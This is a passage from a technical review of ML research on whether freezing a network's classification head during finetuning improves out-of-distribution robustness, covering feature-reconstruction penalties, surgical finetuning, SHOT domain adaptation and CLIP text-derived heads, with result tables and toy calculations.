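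In this example, FRR penalises disagreement between the branches. If the digit branch outputs 1 and the photograph branch outputs 0.2, the penalty is 0.4. Moving either output toward the other reduces the penalty, but lowering the digit branch's output would raise the classification loss. It is therefore better to raise the photograph branch's output, with the digit branch's output serving as its training target.

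The same happens with a biased head. With five copies of the digit feature and the maximum-margin head, the largest reconstruction error is in the photograph's feature and equals 5|g_s − g_c|/6. This may be why FRR improved the network by 6.3 points even when the head above it was an ordinary one, kept frozen.

### The role of the frozen decoder

Addepalli and colleagues freeze the head to stop the backbone from filling its output with copies of one simple feature. In their two-branch network, the photograph branch cannot copy the digit because it never receives it. That branch could still reduce the penalty by discarding information about the photograph, which is roughly how they explain the poor results when all layers were trained.

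The single-feature example suggests that freezing the head may not be enough to prevent this. If both head weights stay at 1 but the decoder can change, the digit feature can grow to 2 for one class and −2 for the other while the photograph feature becomes zero. The logit is then 2 or −2. The decoder can multiply it by 1 to recover the digit feature and by 0 to recover the photograph feature, so the penalty is zero. The network classifies the training images correctly without using the photographs.

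A decoder fixed at one half rules this out, because it predicts that the photograph feature equals half the logit. So the benefit may come from freezing the decoder as much as from freezing the head. The frozen version of the full method keeps both fixed. If the full-finetuning runs trained the decoder along with everything else, the six-point gap between the two versions reflects both differences. The run that combined FRR with an ordinary frozen head is harder to interpret, because an ordinary head has no decoder and the researchers must have fitted one separately or during finetuning.

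The two comparisons without FRR avoid this problem because they use no decoder during finetuning. In those comparisons, freezing the head gained 0.3 and 2.0 points.

### How much the photograph features improved

After applying the full method, Addepalli and colleagues trained another new head on pairs with random digits to test whether the features themselves had improved.

| Photograph-only accuracy | Base network | After FRR-L and FRR-FLFT |
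|---|---|---|
| With the network's own head | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| With a fresh head trained on random digits | 65.1% | 77.4% |
| Network trained from scratch on random digits | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The fresh head's accuracy rose by 12.3 points, so the backbone learned better photograph features. The complete model's accuracy of 68.1% is also higher than the 65.1% that a fresh head achieved with the original features. Retraining only the head, even on random digits, had not reached 68.1%.

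The method closed 16.2 points of the 36.6-point gap to the network trained on random digits, leaving about 20. A fresh head recovered 9 of these, so the network's own head still underused the photograph features. The other 11 reflect what the backbone had not learned.

The model finetuned with all layers and FRR has no matching fresh-head test, so it is unclear whether that model learned worse photograph features than the frozen-head model or learned similar ones and used them less well.

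### What photograph-only accuracy leaves out

Photograph-only accuracy measures how well the network classifies when the digit gives no information, not which half would determine the prediction if the two conflicted. If the head gives every photograph feature a tenth of its former weight, the photograph's contributions to all ten logits shrink by the same factor. As long as the average digit features favour no class, neither the ranking of the classes nor the photograph-only accuracy changes. But with a real digit present, the photograph would have much less influence on the prediction.

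The toy problem shows the same thing, since replacing x₁ with its average, zero, leaves the five-copy head with a score of x₂/3, which has the correct sign for every example. Replication alone therefore does not explain why the base network's photograph-only accuracy was 13 points below that of a fresh head. The head may never have learned to separate the classes well by photograph, because the digits already separated them. The average digit features may also favour some classes over others, which matters more when the photograph's contribution is weak.

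The method also improved, rather than reduced, the network's ability to classify using only the digit, which is the shortcut. With the photograph features averaged, accuracy was 97.4% for the base network, 96.8% after retraining the head with FRR, and 99.5% after finetuning below the frozen head. One would expect this if FRR brings the two branches into agreement.

A classifier of swans and bears trained this way might recognise a swan when its colour is hidden but still call a black swan a bear. Tests with conflicting cues check for this error more directly. Trivedi and colleagues used shuffled digits to do this. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which compares the Adam and SGD optimisers on two-class pairs, reports the worst accuracy across the four combinations of digit and photograph.

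### How far the comparison applies

The separate branches favour the frozen-head method. A photograph branch that receives only photographs has to recognise them, or memorise the training examples, to agree with the digit branch. A shared backbone could bypass the frozen head's constraint without doing either, as the earlier linear examples showed.

The Coloured MNIST result comes from a shared network, so it supports retraining the head with FRR in that setting. But it does not test finetuning the layers below a frozen head.

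The base network started from random weights and trained only on the matching pairs, so it had no features from a broad pretraining dataset to lose. Its photograph features were also weak initially, as the fresh head's 65.1% shows. The comparison therefore tests whether finetuning can strengthen a poorly learned feature, but it provides little evidence about whether freezing the head protects good pretrained features from distortion.

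The experiment also does not include full finetuning from a random head, which could compare very differently with a frozen head.

### Later evidence and alternatives

Addepalli and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2023 under a new title, *Feature Reconstruction From Outputs Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. The conference paper's abstract gives the same headline gain as the preprint, up to 15% in OOD accuracy. The preprint's results show a gain of 16.2 points over the base network, or 15.4 points over the network with an ordinary retrained head.

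No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between full and fixed-head finetuning, but other researchers have reproduced parts of the problem that motivated it. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) used four classes of photograph (automobile, truck, cat and dog), each perfectly matched with a digit. Retraining the head on data from the target distribution raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, compared with a baseline of 87.8%. About half the gap to the baseline remained, which again suggests that the features lacked some information about the photographs. Even when the network chose the wrong class, it could often still tell vehicles from animals.

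Other methods improve the complex features without freezing anything. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) studied an optimiser called SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. On two-class pairs of digits and photographs, a probe for the photograph's class had an error of 12.7% after ordinary training and 10.2% after SAM. This improvement did not depend on separate branches, because the experiment used a single three-layer network.

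To explain the effect, Springer and colleagues use a simpler version that makes the temporary move only in the head but still updates every layer. They argue that it slows the learning of features the network already uses well and weights the training examples more equally. If so, changing the head during training can help the backbone learn complex features even when the head isn't frozen.

Their results also show that the background is not always the simple feature. In a pretrained ResNet-18 finetuned on Waterbirds, a probe made fewer errors on the type of bird (11.7%) than on the background (21.8%). With such a backbone, a penalty that favours the less prominent feature could favour the background.

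Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* that regularisation has largely failed to produce diverse features. They cite the feature replication work but do not test FRR. They instead train first with 10% of the labels wrong, then with the correct labels. On Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, this raised accuracy on mismatched images from 38.5% to 44.1% but lowered it on matching images from 85.2% to 78.1%.

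Training on noisy labels first helped much less when the digits and clothing were perfectly matched. With the digits shuffled, accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. The networks became more sensitive to the clothing: shuffling it lowered accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 98.3% after ordinary training. But when the digit and the clothing conflicted, nearly every prediction still followed the digit.

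There are also simpler ways to obtain a different head before finetuning. Qiu and colleagues found that a head retrained on the original training data was much more robust with a heavy ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. In the toy problem, this penalty removes the advantage of copied features, but it does not require equal weights, because any non-negative weights that add up to 2 have the same penalty, even if they ignore x₂. *HSFM* (2026) edits the frozen features so that the retrained head does better on hard examples. Comparing full and fixed-head finetuning with either kind of head in place of the FRR head would show whether the two-point gain from freezing depends on FRR.

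## Results on natural images and language tasks

The experiment with digits and photographs used a separate backbone for each half of the image, but natural images pass through one shared backbone, which is usually pretrained. A direct test of freezing the head would start two runs from the same backbone and head, train both with the same loss and data, and freeze the head in only one. Apart from one theorem about linear networks, the results below are indirect evidence, because their comparisons also change something other than whether the head is frozen.

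### The FRR head on DomainBed

Addepalli and colleagues also tested their method on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or pictures from different places. A model trains on all the domains but one and then classifies images from the one left out. The score is the average over every choice of left-out domain.

The researchers started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They chose settings by accuracy on new images from the training domains, so the method used no data from the test domain.

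| OOD accuracy | Ordinary training | FRR head | FRR head, then fixed-head finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.2% | 45.1% |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.7% | 66.8% |

The largest gain, 8.0 points, was on TerraIncognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four fixed locations. The new head accounted for 7.6 of those points. Fixed-head finetuning added only 0.4, less than the variation between runs. On DomainNet, the new head added 3.3 points and the finetuning 0.9. On PACS, the finetuning added more than the head, 1.8 points compared with 0.2.

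A fixed camera records the same background in every picture, so an ordinary head may learn to associate a location with the animals common there. This could explain why a head that uses more varied features helps so much on TerraIncognita, but the experiment did not measure reliance on the background.

The results don't isolate the effect of freezing the head, because the preprint's table doesn't include a model that trains all layers with FRR or one that simply trains for longer. The last stage adds 5,000 training steps, or 10,000 on DomainNet. Its average gain of about one point could come from the extra training, the FRR penalty or the frozen head. Still, the results show that fixed-head finetuning can improve OOD accuracy with a shared, pretrained backbone, which the digit experiment could not show.

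The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The detailed results for TerraIncognita list two figures for ordinary training, 46.1% and 47.8%, and the main table uses the lower one. Against the higher figure, the full method gains 6.3 points instead of 8.0.

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of training, reached 66.9% without a special head and 67.9% when combined with FRR. The largest gain was again on TerraIncognita, from 50.0% to 53.2%, while results on OfficeHome and DomainNet each fell by 0.3 points.

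### Training one block at a time

Freezing the head is one of many ways to train only part of a network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) used what they call surgical finetuning, training a single block of layers and freezing everything else, including the head unless it was the part being trained.

This setting differs from the earlier OOD tests because the model gets some labelled examples from the new distribution. It first trains on a large source dataset, then finetunes on a small target dataset, such as 1,000 corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C or 400 images from Waterbirds split equally among the four groups. The test uses other images from the target distribution.

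| Target data | What changes | Before finetuning | All layers | Best single block | Best part to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Image corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| Living-17 | Subgroups of each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | Subgroups of each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
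| CIFAR-Flip | Labels swapped | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Head |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation removed | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Head |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation removed | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Head |

(The paper calls these average accuracies, but 31.7% is very low for an average over balanced groups in a two-class task. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures may be worst-group accuracies.)

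Which layers are best to train depends on how the data has changed. Noise or blur changes the pixels but not the relation between shapes and labels, so the early layers need to adapt. When a spurious correlation disappears, the backbone may already have the right features, and the head needs to weight them differently. The Waterbirds and CelebA results therefore agree with the earlier gains from retraining the head on balanced data. With a frozen head, the backbone would have to change to correct a problem that a new head can correct more directly.

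On corruption and subgroup shifts, the best runs froze the head, but they also froze most of the backbone. Their advantage over full finetuning may therefore come from training fewer weights. A run that froze only the head would separate the two effects.

The advantage of training one block also depends on the amount of target data and the optimiser. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage shrank as the number of target images grew. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, training only a vision transformer's first layer with SGD gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. With AdamW, the scores were 96.9% and 96.4%, and the model already scored 96.2% before finetuning on the target data.

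Choosing the layers automatically helped less with spurious correlations. Lee and colleagues scaled each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 79.9% to 81.4% but only matched full finetuning on Waterbirds (88.0%) and CelebA (82.2%). Training only the head gained four points over full finetuning on CelebA.

### When a frozen head is provably better

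The theory behind surgical finetuning includes a direct comparison, because training only the first layer of a two-layer network is the same as fixed-head finetuning.

Suppose first that the target inputs are a reversible linear transformation of the source inputs, x_new = Ax, and the labels stay the same. If B is the first layer learned on the source data, then replacing it with BA⁻¹ undoes the transformation:

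BA⁻¹x_new = BA⁻¹Ax = Bx

The old head then works perfectly. Training only the head may not be enough, because the old first layer can discard directions that matter in the transformed inputs.

If the labels change instead, freezing the head can make the task impossible. Suppose every label changes sign, the hidden layer uses ReLU, and all the head's weights are positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so no change to the first layer can produce a negative prediction. A new head could solve the task just by reversing the signs of those weights.

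Lee and colleagues compare fixed-head finetuning directly with full finetuning in a linear network. They prove that, for some shifts and small target datasets, fixed-head finetuning reaches zero error on the target distribution, while full finetuning has a positive error throughout training. These shifts add a few new input directions to those in the source data. Fixed-head finetuning learns the new directions and keeps what the model learned about the old ones. Full finetuning also changes the head to fit the new directions, which changes predictions along old directions that the small dataset doesn't cover.

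As a small example of how this happens, suppose the true label is x₁ + x₂ but the source data contained only x₁. The model has one feature and starts with a head of 1 and backbone weights (1, 0), so it predicts x₁ correctly and ignores x₂. The finetuning data contain one example, x = (0, 1) with label 1.

With the head frozen, the second backbone weight rises from 0 to 1, and the model predicts x₁ + x₂ correctly. When both layers train, the difference v² − b₂² stays at 1, where v is the head and b₂ is the second backbone weight. Fitting the example requires vb₂ = 1, so

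v⁴ − v² − 1 = 0

This gives v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. The first backbone weight is still 1, so the model now predicts 1.27x₁ + x₂. It has learned to use the new input, but its prediction from the old one has become less accurate.

The next table repeats the calculation for three starting models that make identical predictions but divide the weight differently between the layers.

| Starting head | Starting backbone weights | Final weight on x₁, both layers train | Final weight on x₁, head frozen |
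|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | 2.13 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.27 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1.03 | 1 |

Freezing matters most when the head is small relative to the backbone. Full finetuning changes a larger head less. The result holds only when the target dataset is small, because another training example along x₁ would also correct the error.

The earlier example with a frozen random head had the opposite outcome because that head was wrong from the start, while here the head comes from accurate training on the source data. The theorem supports freezing a good head when the inputs change but the relation between features and labels stays the same. It does not cover cases where a simple feature competes with a complex one.

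### The frozen classifier in domain adaptation

Freezing parts of a network can also help when the new data have no labels. Lee and colleagues tested MEMO, a method that makes altered copies of each test image and trains the model to classify them consistently and confidently. When the model kept its updates from one image to the next, training all layers lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 1.8%. Training only the first block, which again froze much more than the head, raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%.

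Source-free domain adaptation usually trains much more of the backbone. It starts with unlabelled target images and a model trained on labelled source images that are no longer available, perhaps for privacy reasons. In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) proposed SHOT, which freezes the source classifier, a single linear layer, and adapts the feature extractor. SHOT is therefore a form of fixed-head finetuning without target labels.

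During source training, the loss pulls each class's features towards that class's column in the head. Liang and colleagues also keep the columns equal in length, so no class gains an advantage from a longer one. The columns therefore show roughly where each source class's features lie. If target features come to resemble source features, the old head should classify them confidently.

SHOT turns this into a training loss. Let p(x) be the predicted probabilities for a target image, p̄ their average over all target images, and H the entropy, which is low when a prediction is confident. SHOT minimises

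average of H(p(x)) − H(p̄)

The first term rewards confident predictions. The second rewards using all the classes, which prevents the model from assigning every image to a single class. With two classes, confidently putting every image in the same class gives a loss of 0, while confidently dividing the images equally gives −0.69.

Confident predictions can still be wrong, so SHOT also creates a provisional label for each image. It averages the feature vectors for each class, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then gives each image the label of the nearest average, recalculates the averages and reassigns the labels once. *Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes SHOT as a prominent baseline and explains how it alternates between creating these labels and training the backbone.

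Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on Office-Home and VisDA-C. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four visual styles. In VisDA-C, the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs.

| Training on the target images | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Confidence only | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Confidence and use of all classes | 70.5% | 80.4% |
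| Provisional labels only | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Full method | 71.8% | 82.9% |

Freezing the head is not enough to make adaptation work. With the head frozen, training for confidence alone lowered accuracy on Office-Home by almost five points. The head fixes where each class's features should go, but it does not determine which images belong to each class.

SHOT can also work with an ordinary pretrained head. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), a later paper by the same group, applied it to a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. Accuracy on the Caltech dataset, which covered only some of the ImageNet classes, rose from 69.7% to 83.3%.

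### What happens when the source classifier is replaced

A plausible reason to freeze the head under SHOT's loss is that a trainable head could make the predictions confident without making the target features more like the source features. Its columns could move towards the target features, or its parameters could grow. For example, if the logits of two classes differ by 1, the more likely class has a probability of 73%. Doubling the head's parameters raises this to 88% and lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37 without changing the features.

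This argument does not show how much freezing helps in practice. The ablations above vary the losses, and others vary the normalisation layers, but none compares a frozen head with a trained one.

The closest result comes from SHOT++, the extended method in *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. SHOT++ first runs SHOT with a frozen head, then trains a new, randomly initialized head together with the adapted backbone. This second stage uses the most confident predictions as labels and learns from the other images with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method.

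| Accuracy | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| Source model, then second stage | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 72.0% | 85.5% |
| SHOT, then second stage | 73.0% | 87.3% |

(This version of SHOT has an extra loss, so its results differ slightly from those above.)

After SHOT, a second training stage replaced the frozen head and raised average accuracy by one to two points. But this stage also changed the training method, and the new method helped even when it used only the unadapted source model's predictions and not its weights. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of unfreezing the head. Despite the higher average, accuracy on trucks in VisDA-C fell from 49.1% to 28.8%, perhaps because some of the confident predictions used as labels were wrong.

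Other researchers have frozen the source head for similar reasons. *Feature Alignment by Uncertainty and Self-Training for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) keeps the head frozen because it encodes the distribution of the source features. *Casting a BAIT for Offline and Online Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses the source classifier as an anchor, adds a second classifier, and trains the backbone to move the target features to the same side of both decision boundaries.

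The opposite choice can also be reasonable, though neither of the following results tests SHOT's frozen head. *Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026) adapts detectors of fake images by keeping the features frozen and changing the decision boundary, arguing that updating the backbone may be unnecessary if the features already contain the information needed to separate the target classes. In *Rethinking the Role of Pre-Trained Networks in Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2022), a separate pretrained network helps label the target images. On a subset of Office-Home, updating only that network's classifier worked best overall. Updating its features risked making its predictions agree with the adapting model's too quickly, so it would no longer provide independent information.

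None of this prevents errors from a shortcut that the source head already uses. In the earlier example of swans and bears, suppose the source head relies on colour and the unlabelled target images show black swans and polar bears. The model would confidently classify the black swans as bears and the polar bears as swans. If the two animals are equally common, SHOT's loss would already be near its minimum. The provisional labels are derived from these wrong predictions, so they would probably contain the same errors. A trained head would have the same problem, because swapping the two class names doesn't change the confidence and class-balance terms.

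### Heads built from class names

As described earlier, CLIP's text encoder can turn class names into a head. If t_k is the text vector for class k and g(x) is the output of the image encoder, the model predicts the class with the highest score:

t_kᵀg(x)

The columns of the head are the text vectors. They come from pretraining on images with captions, so they have not been fitted to the backgrounds or styles in the finetuning data.

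Text-derived heads are also large, in that a small change in the features can change the prediction a lot. CLIP scales its text vectors and image features to length one, then multiplies their dot products by about 100. If two class vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the difference between them has a length of 0.45, or 45 after multiplication. Moving the features by 0.05 along that difference turns a tie between the classes into a 90% prediction for one of them. Finetuning from this head may therefore need little feature movement, as it does from a large probed head.

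Even so, full finetuning usually loses some of CLIP's OOD accuracy. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for preventing this loss. They finetuned CLIP models on ImageNet and averaged OOD accuracy over related test sets, such as sketches and artistic renditions.

| Method | ViT-B/32: ID | ViT-B/32: OOD | ViT-B/16: ID | ViT-B/16: OOD | ResNet-50: ID | ResNet-50: OOD |
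|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-derived head, no finetuning | 63.3% | 49.8% | 68.3% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 43.6% |
| Full finetuning | 76.2% | 45.4% | 81.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 41.6% |
| FLYP | 76.4% | 46.5% | 82.3% | 56.3% | 76.1% | 41.1% |
| L2-SP | 77.6% | 47.5% | 75.5% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| LDIFS | 77.3% | 50.1% | 81.4% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 41.7% |
| CAR-FT | 77.6% | 48.3% | 82.7% | 59.3% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
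| Lipsum-FT | 76.3% | 45.3% | 81.4% | 54.6% | 76.0% | 41.8% |
| CaRot | 77.4% | 47.6% | 82.8% | 58.9% | 76.2% | 41.8% |
| Functional regularisation | 79.0% | 52.2% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 76.9% | 46.3% |

Full finetuning raised ID accuracy by 13 to 16 points and lowered OOD accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The methods compared do not differ in whether the head is trained, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about freezing it. It does show how much accuracy can depend on limiting changes to other parts of the model.

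FLYP finetunes CLIP on its original training task, matching images with text. It updates both encoders, so the class vectors change, but they remain outputs of the text encoder instead of becoming independent weights. FLYP scored about 1 and 2 points higher OOD than ordinary full finetuning on the two vision transformers and half a point lower on the ResNet.

L2-SP penalises changes to the weights, and LDIFS penalises changes to the image features. On the vision transformers, LDIFS recovered all of the OOD accuracy that full finetuning had lost, which suggests that feature changes contributed to the drop. On the ResNet, it recovered almost none. L2-SP did better than LDIFS on ViT-B/16 OOD, but lost six points of ID accuracy.

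Lipsum-FT, which Nam and colleagues proposed, uses frozen text vectors in its penalty. For random texts with vectors t₁, …, t_M, and a feature change δ, the penalty is proportional to

Σ (tᵢᵀδ)²

This is like attaching a second, frozen head made from random phrases and penalizing changes in its scores. Feature changes perpendicular to all the text vectors are not penalized. If the vectors covered every direction equally, the penalty would be equivalent to the one in LDIFS.

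Lipsum-FT barely improved on full finetuning in Yuan and colleagues' runs, though their training settings may have affected this result. For ViT-B/16, their full finetuning averaged 54.1% out of distribution, compared with 57.1% when Nam and colleagues started it from a text-derived head. The models scored almost the same in both papers before finetuning, which suggests that the tests were similar. Yuan and colleagues used a peak learning rate three times as high as Nam and colleagues did, and their starting head may also have differed.

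The paper's own method, a functional regularisation called FRR-FT, had the best ID and OOD accuracy with all three backbones. It is unrelated to the FRR penalty of Addepalli and colleagues. The method creates altered versions of the training images and penalises the squared difference between the finetuned and original models' outputs on them. A second penalty encourages the model to make similar predictions for an image and its altered version.

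This constrains the head and backbone together. If both are trained, the features can change as long as the head compensates. With a frozen head W, a feature change δ changes the output by Wᵀδ, so the first penalty directly limits the feature changes that affect the output. A ten-class head leaves most directions in a 512-dimensional feature space unconstrained, while a head with a thousand varied ImageNet classes could constrain nearly all of them.

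Used alone with ViT-B/32, the second penalty raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5% and ID accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6%. Some of the improvement therefore came from training on altered images, not just from staying close to the original model.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and finetuned models after training. If the head was frozen, it is the same in both models, so averaging changes only the backbone. If the head was trained, averaging also moves it part of the way back to the original text-derived head. Improvements from WiSE-FT can therefore come from partly restoring the head, the backbone or both.

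### When the text-derived head starts badly

A text-derived head is less useful when pretraining did not prepare CLIP for the task. Yuan and colleagues also used iWildCam, which contains animal photographs from 323 camera locations and test images from 91 others. Without finetuning, ViT-B/16 correctly classified only 10.6% of the ID images and 15.2% of the OOD images.

Full finetuning raised OOD accuracy to 64.1%, and functional regularisation to 78.3%. The other penalties gave between 68.0% and 75.3%. The original model's predictions were so poor that preserving them can hardly explain these gains. The penalties more likely reduced overfitting to the training locations.

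For such a task, the text-derived head may also be a poor target for the backbone, because the vectors for rare species' names might not reflect how the animals differ visually. Comparing a frozen text-derived head, a frozen probed head and a trained head on iWildCam would show whether this matters, especially if the test also changed the backgrounds behind the same animals.

### New and reused heads in language models

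With language models, one can similarly either add a new classification head or turn the task into filling in a blank and reuse the pretrained output layer. For example, the model might read two sentences and fill in "yes" if the first implies the second and "no" if it does not. The output layer has a vector for every word in the vocabulary, and the vectors for "yes" and "no" act as the columns of a two-class head.

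The reused head starts with information from pretraining, whereas a new head usually starts with small random weights. If the model already tends to choose the right word, finetuning has less error to correct, much as when CLIP starts from a text-derived head. This may help explain why Malladi and colleagues often found nearly linear training behaviour with this kind of task.

Many language models use the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words. Freezing a reused head in these models also freezes the input word vectors, unless one first makes separate copies. Without separate copies, a comparison of frozen and trained heads would also change how part of the backbone is trained.

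HANS tests whether a sentence-pair model assumes that one sentence implies another because they share the same words. For example, "The judge was followed by the clerk" does not imply "The judge followed the clerk", though nearly all the words match. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of HANS right, so overall accuracy can be misleading and the results for the "no" examples matter most.

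Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that models with a reused output layer relied more on word overlap after finetuning than before. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduced this reliance. Reusing an informative head therefore does not prevent finetuning from introducing a shortcut.

This evidence about freezing is indirect, because the models are compared before and after finetuning and the penalty limits changes throughout the network. A direct test would finetune the same fill-in-the-blank model twice, once with its output vectors frozen and once with them trained, then compare accuracy on the "no" examples in HANS.

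With LoRA, it is easy to overlook whether the head is frozen. When people use LoRA to finetune a model that generates text, they usually freeze the output layer and train small updates inside the backbone, but when they add a classification head, they normally train it. Two LoRA experiments can therefore differ in whether the head is frozen, and both also differ from full finetuning in how freely the backbone can change.
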